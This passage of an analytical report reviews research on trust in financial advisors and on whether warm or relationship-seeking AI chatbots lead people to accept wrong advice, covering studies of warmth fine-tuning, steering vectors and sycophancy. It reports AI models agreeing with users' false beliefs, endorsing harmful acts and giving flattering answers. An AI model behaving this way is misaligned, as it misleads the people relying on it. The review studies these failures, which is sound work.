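Advice has been rated better elsewhere, though perhaps only because the standards differed. The UK regulator's review, *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector*, used mystery shopping at six major banks and building societies. Financial Planning Today reported that 75% of the advice was good, that 11% of customers got unsuitable advice and that in 15% of cases the advisor had not gathered enough information to tell. A European Commission study of 1,200 visits in 27 countries, described by Anagol and colleagues, rated nearly 60% of advice unsuitable. But its graders counted recommendations of shares or mutual funds as too risky, a standard that most economists would reject. We can't use these figures to rank countries. The Australian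 result is valuable because it has both sets of ratings for the same advice.

A second opinion would catch some of these errors. Anagol and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, who asked people about choosing dental care. Participants recognized that a second opinion could be valuable, but said they were reluctant to seek one if they already had a relationship with their dentist. Their answers may not match what they would do in a real dental visit, and a long relationship isn't the same as a warm one. This is still the most direct evidence in these studies that a relationship can stop people from checking.

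### How easy questions build trust

Clients do judge their advisors, but only by the few answers they can check, and an advisor can influence which answers those are.

*First Impressions Matter* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) tested this in an online experiment in which participants had money at stake. They more often followed advisors who gave good advice before bad advice. In what Agnew and colleagues call a confirmation strategy, the advisor starts with topics easy enough for the client to recognize a correct answer, and gets them right. When a hard topic comes up, the client can't judge the answer, so she relies on her opinion of the advisor. The tactic depends on the order and difficulty of the topics, so the advisor doesn't need to be charming.

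The two invented advisors from earlier, one right 9 times in 10 and the other 6 times in 10, show how this can happen. A client thinks she is equally likely to have hired either one. Her advisor answers three easy questions, such as whether to pay off a credit card before buying shares, and she can see that he is right each time. If she treats these as typical questions, each correct answer multiplies the odds that he is the better advisor by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After three answers the odds are about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

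She has already made a mistake by not keeping her estimate close to 50%. Nearly any advisor gets the credit card question right, so the three answers are almost no evidence.

The fourth question is how to invest her pension. She has no idea whether his answer is correct, so it shouldn't change her estimate. But if she assumes he is right because he has been right so far, she counts the answer as a fourth success and her estimate rises to 84%, even if the answer is terrible.

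If he had opened with an obvious blunder, her estimate would have dropped to 20%. If she had then read his unclear pension advice as a second blunder, it would have fallen to 6%. The same pension advice can therefore raise or lower her estimate, depending on how he opened.

In a follow-up study, Agnew and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model of limited memory, in which people interpret unclear signals as confirming what they already believe. This confirmation bias reinforced the effect of first impressions, and together they can change how much clients are willing to pay an advisor.

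A track record like the one in Sun and colleagues' experiment is informative only when later questions resemble the earlier ones. Agnew and colleagues' experiment began with the questions on which advisors differ least.

University of Sydney (2016) describes trust in these advisors as "easily manipulated". Some salespeople surely manipulate it on purpose, but honest advisors also tend to begin a first meeting with the budget and credit cards and get to the pension later. That order can build undeserved trust even when the advisor doesn't intend it.

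### Did these advisors exploit their clients?

An advisor who profits from bad advice exploits a client's trust only if he would not give that advice if it earned him nothing or if the client knew better. An advisor who is sincerely wrong will give the same bad advice to every client in the same position and follow it himself.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal investments of a large sample of Canadian advisors with those of their clients. The advisors typically invested their own money the way they advised clients to. They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive active funds and diversified too little. Their net returns were −3% a year, about the same as their clients'.

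An advisor might hold bad investments just so he can tell clients he owns them too. Linnainmaa and colleagues checked this by following advisors who left the industry. The former advisors kept holding expensive portfolios when they no longer had clients, so most of them probably believed in what they had been selling.

In the audit by Mullainathan and colleagues, advisors encouraged return-chasing and pushed active funds. We would expect this from people who earn more that way, but also from people who invest their own savings that way. The audit shows that advice tended to favor the advisors' interests, but it can't show that the advisors knew the advice was bad.

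The evidence of exploitation is stronger in India, because the advice there changed with things that should not matter to a sincere agent. Agents were more likely to recommend the wrong product to clients who seemed to know less about insurance. They also recommended one product less often when a new rule made them disclose its commission. When a client needed term insurance but favored whole life, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance if he mentioned a rival agent instead of a friend. This last result deserves less weight because it appeared in only one subgroup, and even there agents did not become more likely to recommend term insurance alone. But together these results mean that at least some agents were able to give better advice and did so only under pressure.

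Others may not have known any better. In a survey reported by the Deccan Chronicle, 60% of Indian life insurance agents did not understand the internal rate of return, the yearly percentage a policy earns on the money paid in. An agent who doesn't understand it can hardly compare a whole life policy with a savings account. One agent in Anagol and colleagues' study offered a tester a "term" policy that was actually whole life. He may have been lying or confused, and the tester would have had trouble telling which. Agents for government-owned insurers were 12 percentage points less likely to include term insurance in their recommendations. Anagol and colleagues suggest that these agents may take advantage of the greater trust that poorer households place in state companies, or may know less about the product, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

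Egan's bonds fall in between. A broker would find it hard to sincerely believe that the more expensive of two identical bonds is better. He might not know about the cheaper one, but he would know his own fee. The higher sales of the worse bond are therefore good evidence that payments distorted what brokers sold, but weaker evidence that individual brokers knowingly cheated their clients.

The 2012 Australian study mainly shows that clients couldn't tell how good their advice was. In 78% of cases the advisor earned commissions or a percentage of the client's assets, and ASIC saw examples where this affected the advice. But the overall grades don't compare these cases with the other 22%. The 2006 survey did make such a comparison, and Money Management reported that unlawful advice was three to six times more common when the advisor had a conflict of interest. Conflicted advisors may also have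 been less well trained, but it seems unlikely that training alone could explain such a large gap.

A more recent Australian review found both problems in the same files. ASIC examined 100 cases in 2025 in which advisors had helped clients set up self-managed super funds, which are private pension funds run by their members. In 62 cases, the file failed to demonstrate that the advisor had met the legal duty to act in the client's best interests. In 27, ASIC had significant concerns that the advice had harmed the client, and in 24 of those it was also concerned that the advisor had prioritized their own interests or those of their firm or an associate. ASIC chose the files because they looked risky, so these are not rates for the whole industry. Its commissioner also criticized advisors who act as "order-takers". People often want such a fund because they expect more control over their savings,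 and an advisor who agrees to set one up pleases the client and earns a fee.

Sincere error and self-interest can also coexist in one advisor or firm. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft of the Canadian study, found that advisors sometimes made trades that served only themselves, but that differences in advisors' beliefs explained most of the variation in how much they earned from clients. A firm that depends on commissions has good reason to hire people who believe in expensive funds, because they sell them sincerely. The firm then profits from its clients' trust even if none of its advisors lies.

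A sincere advisor may be harder for a client to guard against than an insincere one. Banning commissions would remove his conflict of interest but not change his beliefs. Asking him what he does with his own money wouldn't help either, because most of the Canadian advisors could have answered truthfully that they owned the same kinds of funds as their clients.

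## Do people trust and follow an AI advisor more when it is warm?

It is hard to isolate the effect of warmth in studies of human advisors. A friendly advisor may also be more experienced than an unfriendly one or sell different products, and researchers can't randomly assign warmth to advisors. With an LLM, researchers can change the manner with a few lines of instructions, give two groups of people the same advice in different manners, and see whether one group trusts it more or follows it more often.

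In seven experiments from 2025 and 2026, people often preferred a warmer AI, and in one experiment they said they trusted it more. But when the advice stayed the same, a warmer manner usually had no detectable effect on what people decided. The main exception is a quiz in which half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

### Trust in a warm or competent manner

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people with an average age of 21 chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the model's instructions set its warmth and competence separately at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each of these 58 tried all nine combinations while discussing a topic such as biology or relationship advice, and rated each version on several 7-point scales, including a single question about how much they trusted it.

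Trust rose by about 0.6 points when warmth went from minimal to maximal, and by about 2.3 points when competence did. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that the effect of warmth depended on competence, so a chatbot that seemed incompetent gained about as much trust from being warm as one that seemed competent.

"Competence" here means a manner the researchers asked the model to adopt, which their instructions associated with intelligence, efficiency, skillfulness and confidence. Nobody measured whether the answers were correct. A model told to show minimal competence may have given worse answers, in which case participants were right to trust it less. Or it may have given the same facts less confidently, in which case the 2.3 points are the effect of a confident manner. Either is possible, so the experiment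 doesn't show that people trust accurate AI more than inaccurate AI.

The instructions for warmth have a similar problem. They list trustworthiness and sincerity as warm traits, along with friendliness and kindness, so some of the extra trust may have come from the model presenting itself as trustworthy.

The other 57 participants talked to versions that varied in empathy. Telling the model to take the user's point of view raised trust by about half a point. Telling it to share the user's feelings didn't detectably change trust, though people found it more human-like. Trust may have risen because the answers were more useful rather than because participants felt understood, since the instruction to take the user's point of view raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.8 points and ratings of its understanding by only 0.3.

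*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared trust with the quality of people's decisions. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university, assigned half to a comparison of two advisor personalities, and analyzed data from 31 of that half. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, for example a cautious person who wants regular dividends. Participants discussed four stocks with an AI advisor and ranked them, then repeated the exercise with a second advisor. A financial expert had scored every stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met.

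One advisor was instructed to be extroverted, agreeable and open, with low conscientiousness and neuroticism, and the other, conscientious advisor was instructed to be the opposite on all five traits. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted advisor (5.5 against 4.9 on a 7-point scale), but their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it. The average rank correlation was 0.12 with the extroverted advisor and 0.26 with the conscientious one, where 1 is a perfect match and random rankings would average 0.

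Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that personality can lead investors to trust an advisor that gives worse advice. The evidence that investors preferred the extroverted advisor is fairly solid (p = 0.005), but the evidence that its advice was worse is weaker. The paper reports no significance test for the gap between the average correlations of 0.12 and 0.26. Correlations between random rankings of four items have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the difference between two averages of 31 such correlations has a standard error of about 0.15. Chance could easily produce the observed gap of 0.14.

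The evidence on trust is also thin. Across all participants, emotional trust (feeling content to rely on the advisor) was almost the same for both personalities. It differed only among participants whose preferences both advisors had mostly understood, at 5.2 against 4.7. This subgroup was small, apparently 17 people, since all its reported averages are whole numbers divided by 17. Trust in the advisor's knowledge of the stocks did not differ in the full sample or the subgroup.

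Even if the extroverted advisor really was worse, differences other than its friendliness could explain why people preferred it. Its instructions also asked for low conscientiousness. It used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and Takayanagi and colleagues saw it dwell on the strengths of an investment while overlooking serious drawbacks. Several participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and thought the other advisor was less confident.

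The other half of the study gives better evidence of miscalibrated trust. It compared an advisor that used what it had learned about the investor's preferences with one that didn't. When the first advisor had understood those preferences, participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with the expert's, against 0.11 for the second advisor. When it had misunderstood them, the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to favor unsuitable stocks. Yet they gave the two advisors the same average score for competence, 5.69 out of 7, and nearly the same score for emotional trust. Neither advisor had instructions to be especially warm, so people can fail to notice bad advice from an AI even without added warmth.

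### Decisions when the advice stays the same

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) isolated warmth more cleanly by keeping the arguments identical. Its 407 UK participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They answered again after questioning an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

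The warm assistant opened by praising the question and added emojis. Half the participants also got explanations that referred to their work, studies or hobbies. Every version used the same prewritten arguments.

The assistant with neither warmth nor personal references reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either feature alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither.

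Among participants who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever version of the advisor they talked to. Warmth had no detectable effect on these decisions or on trust.

These results suggest that this kind of warmth didn't help the assistant persuade people, but they don't show that friendliness backfires. The versions also differed in length and readability, and when Yazan and colleagues adjusted for this, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant. They suggest that emojis may look unprofessional when the subject is a flood budget. The experiment could still have missed a small effect on decisions in either direction.

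The high rate of rejection shouldn't be read as pure deference to AI either. The assistant presented only one side, and nobody replied to it on behalf of the experts. A human who made the same arguments might have changed just as many minds. Participants also had nothing to lose, since the city was imaginary.

In their stock-ranking experiment, where tailored arguments changed decisions without raising trust, Rahman and colleagues separately matched the AI's manner to some participants' personalities. This is related to warmth but not the same. The AI adjusted the length, tone, punctuation and hedging of its replies, so a very outgoing person got exclamation marks and emojis while a reserved person got quieter replies.

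With a matched manner, 53.3% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it. That difference was no longer statistically significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes tested. There was also no sign that the matched manner drew people toward the AI's own ranking. They moved toward it by an average of 1.22 with matching and 1.25 without it, on a scale where the largest possible move is 4. Participants who received the tailored arguments did say that the AI had influenced them more, so they were at least partly aware of its influence.

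*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite combination, a large difference in trust but no detectable difference in behavior. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The 572 participants include those who served as human advisors.

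People rated the AI advisor as far more trustworthy than the human one. The gap was 0.92 standard deviations, so if we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the AI advisor would give the higher rating about three times in four. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect, since the results are compatible with the AI changing average donations by anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1, compared with no advice.

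Maier and colleagues did not vary warmth. Their AI advisor differed from the human ones in many ways, writing about eight times as many words, sharing more facts and giving more reasons. The researchers also coded 87% of AI advisors as affirming what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47% of human advisors. The human advisors were untrained strangers with no particular knowledge of charities, so it was reasonable to trust a well-informed chatbot more.

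This trust may not have changed donations because the AI and human advisors recommended similar amounts. In the chat logs, when advisors named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so a participant who followed the AI's advice would have given about the same as one who followed a person's. When asked directly how to split the money, outside these conversations, the model gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to what people already wanted, so someone could trust it completely and still give what they would have given anyway.

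### A quiz with wrong answers

The last three experiments used tasks with no correct answer, so they couldn't test for overreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used factual questions. Each of its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. Participants earned £0.10 per correct answer.

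The researchers generated neutral answers, then had the model rewrite them in a warm style. The warm answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Earlier research had relied on people's reports of whether they checked.

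When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Both versions made the same claims, so this is the clearest evidence so far that a warm manner can cause overreliance. In their later paper on the flood barrier, the researchers describe the influence as subtle and say that warmth increased acceptance mainly when people were uncertain.

An increase limited to wrong answers would damage calibration in a way that a general rise in reliance would not. Suppose users of a neutral chatbot accept 85% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, for a calibration score of 0.35. If warmth raised both figures by 10 points, the score would stay the same. If it raised only the second, the score would fall to 0.25. (These numbers are invented.)

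Warmth might matter more when the chatbot is wrong because someone who checks its answer is then more likely to find sources that disagree and have to decide which to believe. A pleasant manner can influence that decision. If the answer is correct, someone who checks will usually find support for it and accept it whether or not the chatbot is warm.

Warmth doesn't seem to have worked by stopping people from checking. Some participants checked every answer and others never saw a need to. This depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots in general, rather than on the particular answer. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the quiz, so someone who had caught the chatbot in several mistakes might have reported lower trust as a result of checking.

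Participants who checked the chatbot's answers with another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This is probably partly because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question. A participant who searched to check whether the *Anopheles* mosquito was the single man-eating animal with the most victims could easily find pages that seemed to confirm it. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat. Web search should work better against errors that a chatbot has made up. But a lot of financial advice resembles these questions, because someone who doubts a recommendation to buy an expensive fund can find many websites that recommend it too.

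### Four weeks with a friendlier AI

Human advisors build rapport over years, and a greeting and some emojis are a poor imitation of it. The closest thing to a test of a longer relationship is the four-week trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday.

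The researchers controlled how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship. Its relationship-seeking behavior went well beyond an ordinary friendly tone and included humor, simulated emotion, talking about itself, taking an interest in the user and even claiming to have had human experiences.

They did not write instructions for the model, because users can undo those by asking it to behave differently. Instead, they changed its internal calculations. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained one more list of numbers, called a steering vector, which they added to the activations at one layer of the model Llama 3.1:

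new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a cool, formal reply to the same message. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and cool, formal ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The multiplier λ controls how much of the vector is added or subtracted. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at −1 it avoids one. Each participant had one of five λ settings for the whole month.

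Steering controlled a model's relationship-seeking much more firmly than written instructions did. Halfway through simulated conversations, a user asked the AI to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions then changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models changed by less than 0.25.

The weekly questions covered attachment and not trust as such. On scales from 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking AI (λ above 0) differed from those with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0) as follows:

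| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance, by their own account | +2.7 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The last row matters most for advice. After a month, people felt closer to the friendlier AI but did not think it was more useful. If rapport made an advisor seem more competent, we would expect them to have rated the friendlier AI as more useful too.

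Reliance rose only a little. The measure averaged two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second is about following advice, and it is self-reported.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's manner did. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss their personal and emotional lives and half to debate government policy. Reliance was 8.6 points higher in the personal group, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking, and the gap grew over the month. Part of the gap is to be expected, because people debating policy get little advice they could act on.

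Liking and attachment moved in different directions over time. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the other kind, but by the twentieth that advantage had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, and did so faster among people with a relationship-seeking AI. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, whichever version of the AI they had, and this feeling declined fastest with the relationship-seeking ones.

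Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. In total, 44% did so, but the share was not significantly higher for relationship-seeking versions overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

Liking and attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about 0.5 and were lower at full strength. Kirk and colleagues compared their steered model with 100 other models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of 0.28. Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

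The trial did not measure the quality of the advice. The steering left the model's scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning roughly unchanged, but its sycophancy score rose steadily with λ, so the friendlier versions may have given worse advice.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What varied | Did the advice differ? | Stated trust | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth and apparent competence | Perhaps; nobody checked accuracy | Higher with warmth, much higher with competence | Not measured |
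| Takayanagi and colleagues | Extroverted or conscientious advisor | Yes, the extroverted one was more positive | Higher only in a small subgroup | Further from the expert's ranking, but possibly by chance |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood barrier | Praise and emojis; personal references | Same arguments | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Rahman and colleagues | Matched manner; tailored arguments | Same ranking and evidence | No detectable change | Changed by tailored arguments, not reliably by manner |
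| Maier and colleagues | AI, human or no advisor | Yes, but the suggested sums were similar | Much higher for AI | No detectable change |
| Yazan and colleagues, quiz | Warm or neutral chatbot | Same answers, half of them wrong | Only trust in chatbots generally | More agreement with wrong answers when warm |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking, for four weeks | Not measured; sycophancy rose | Attachment measured instead | Slightly more reliance, by people's own account |

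Some of the disagreement comes from measuring trust and decisions separately. Trust affects a decision only when the advice differs from what the person would have done anyway. Participants in the donation experiment trusted the AI a great deal, but it mostly endorsed their own plans. Rahman and colleagues cite another charity experiment, by Genç and colleagues, in which an AI's personality changed how trustworthy and competent people found it but not how much they donated. Higher trust could still do harm later, when the advisor recommends something the client would otherwise have refused, but neither experiment tested this.

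Only two of the seven experiments compared people's decisions with a right answer. Both pointed toward harm from the friendlier advisor, although the result from Takayanagi and colleagues may be due to chance. The experiments that found no effect of manner on decisions used questions on which reasonable people could differ. They show that a warm manner doesn't reliably push people toward whatever an AI recommends, but they can't show whether it makes people worse at rejecting bad advice.

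People may also notice warmth mainly by comparison. Participants in the experiments by Kadambi and colleagues and by Takayanagi and colleagues tried several versions, so they could compare a friendly one with a curt one. In the flood barrier and stock-ranking experiments, each person met only one version, and trust did not change. Someone who always uses the same chatbot is more like these participants, whereas someone choosing between two apps can compare them.

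People also rated the "neutral" chatbots in these experiments above the midpoint for warmth, at 4.5 out of 7 in the flood barrier experiment and 4.8 in the quiz. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth stopped adding to trust beyond a medium level. If chatbots already have most of the warmth that affects trust, adding emojis will reveal little about its effect, and a better experiment would compare them with a cooler version. Kirk and colleagues included cooler versions and found clear effects on attachment. It's still possible that warmth already contributes to people's trust in ordinary chatbots in a way that experiments with extra warmth can't detect.

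Time probably explains some of the rest. A second trial by Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 people a single session with the same range of AI versions. A month later, relationship-seeking had not detectably changed how much they wanted AI companionship in the future, whereas it had raised that wish by about 6 points after four weeks of daily use. A single session therefore exaggerates how much people will enjoy a friendly AI, because the novelty fades, and misses the attachment that comes with repeated use. A real test of the worry would combine a relationship lasting weeks with advice whose quality the researchers controlled, and no experiment has yet done this.

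A warm manner could also do harm by affecting which advisor people choose, even if it doesn't change how they respond to any single piece of advice. Participants in the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues were more willing to use the extroverted advisor even though they did not think it knew more. In the money doctors model, being the client's favorite lets a manager charge more. The two invented advisors from earlier are right 9 times in 10 and 6 times in 10, and clients follow 80% of the advice from either one. If the weaker advisor is friendlier and this draws 20 clients away from the better one, the expected number of those clients who act on wrong advice rises from 1.6 to 6.4 for each question they all ask. An experiment that assigns each participant an advisor can't detect this harm, because participants don't choose their advisor.

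## Does making an AI model warm make its advice worse?

Several of the experiments so far kept the advice the same, but a warm manner might also make the advice worse. People who want to seem kind often tell white lies, and LLMs learn from text people have written. A model trained to sound kind might therefore start telling white lies too.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies, continuing its training until it wrote in a similar way.

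The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions from four tests, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models did worse on all four. Their error rates were 4.9 percentage points higher on trivia and 8.6 points higher on medicine.

The researchers also repeated the questions with a sentence or two added. Some additions expressed a feeling or an attitude toward the model. Others suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. On average, the warm models made this many more errors than the originals:

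| What the user added to the question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points. These averages reach only the bottom of that range, and only when the user is sad or mistaken, so the abstract's range seems to describe the worst combinations of model and question. Even 7.4 points is a lot for an advisor, because if clients follow 80% of the advice whatever its quality, they act on about six more wrong answers in every hundred.

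The result for sadness is worrying because unhappy people may be more likely to ask AI for advice, as financially stressed people were in the Gallup study. But Ibrahim and colleagues attached feelings to unrelated factual questions. They acknowledge that people may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question in practice, in which case their tests would exaggerate the risk.

### Was the warmth to blame?

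Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but the difference in length accounts for less than half a point of the 7.4.

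In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, and their error rates were consistently lower than those of the warm versions. Instructing the original models to be warm also raised errors, but by less, and not for every model and test.

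The cold replies were not a neutral comparison, though, because they were direct and concise, which might itself help accuracy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison by fine-tuning three models on conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. On the tests of trivia, misconceptions and medicine that both teams used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell mainly because the training data was a poor match for the tests, and that warmth is not the root cause.

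This seriously challenges the original finding, at least for small models. All three of Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, whereas the cold comparison used models with 32 billion or more. In the original study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge, so small models may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations, which gave fine-tuning more opportunity to do harm. Their sycophancy test couldn't have shown much either way, because the models already agreed with the user about 95% of the time before fine-tuning.

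A second experiment in the same paper suggests that warmth does harm performance, but more narrowly. This time the training examples resembled the tests. One version of each model learned to be warm about everything, and another learned to match its tone to the subject, such as being professional about medicine. The uniformly warm versions did as well as the others, or better, on misconceptions and medical exam questions. They did worse on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives without pressure. Their scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points, while the versions with a varied tone lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6.

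This fits the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the friendlier models were more sycophantic but had about the same level of knowledge as the others. If the pattern is general, a warm model can still produce the correct answer but is more likely to give a different one when the user seems to want it. That would explain why the gap widened in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues when users held a false belief. It would also mean that a standard exam could miss the problem.

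The evidence about emotion is less consistent. When Shi and colleagues put questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages, their models became slightly less sycophantic, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of six cases. The largest drop, from 43% to 29%, was in a model with no warmth training, which sometimes referred emotional users to crisis services instead of answering the medical question.

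### Do newer models have the same problem?

The five models in the original study date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Large developers also shape a chatbot's manner through longer and more varied training, and can reward accuracy at the same time. Ibrahim and colleagues think their findings apply most directly to companies that fine-tune an existing model, much as the study did, to build companionship or counseling apps. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

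Recent models still often give in to users. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model talked with a simulated user who pushed for a preferred answer over five messages, for example by insisting without new evidence that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. Another AI graded the conversations for sycophancy and, separately, for whether the model had acknowledged what the user was going through, so a model could sympathize without losing marks for sycophancy.

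The models failed on sycophancy in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and kept the harder of two versions where they could, so these rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so tests that ask a single question may miss most of the problem.

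Pulipaka and colleagues tested the reverse of making a model warmer by instructing eight models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, from 64% to 7% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. But all eight also became worse at acknowledging the user's feelings, and Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Warmth and agreement therefore still tend to rise or fall together in recent models when an instruction mentions only one of them. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth avoided most of the trade-off in the four models tested with it.

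### What happens when an AI sides with the user

Most requests for advice have no answer that can be marked right or wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

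The 49% figure seems to be in percentage points, because one of the human baselines is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases and the humans in none. A third set of questions described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

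The Reddit baseline is open to objection because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate had to be zero. People who judge strangers online may also be harsher than most, or have different norms. The researchers tried other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers, and report that the finding held. Another problem is that, for general advice and harmful acts, the rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, so a model that mostly offered balanced suggestions and occasionally said "good idea" would get a high score. For a typical model, only 885 of 3,027 answers about general advice (29%) were counted.

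Whatever the exact rate, we also need to know what this kind of agreement does to people. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that did one or the other. The table gives the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, on 7-point scales:

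| | Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | Imagined dispute, reply labeled human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

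In the imagined disputes, the endorsing reply contradicted the consensus, but people trusted its source more. By that standard, trust rose as the advice got worse, when calibrated trust would have fallen. Some participants described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair. We can't tell whether trust also rose as advice got worse in the real conflicts, because nobody knew who had been right, and some of the people who came away feeling justified may have been right.

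The first experiment also separated warmth from sycophancy. Half the participants read a friendly, human-like reply and half read a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. The harm came from the endorsement, which did about as much in either style. For someone deciding whether to put her savings into her employer's shares, a chatbot's friendly tone may matter mainly because it makes the chatbot more likely to tell her what she hopes to hear.

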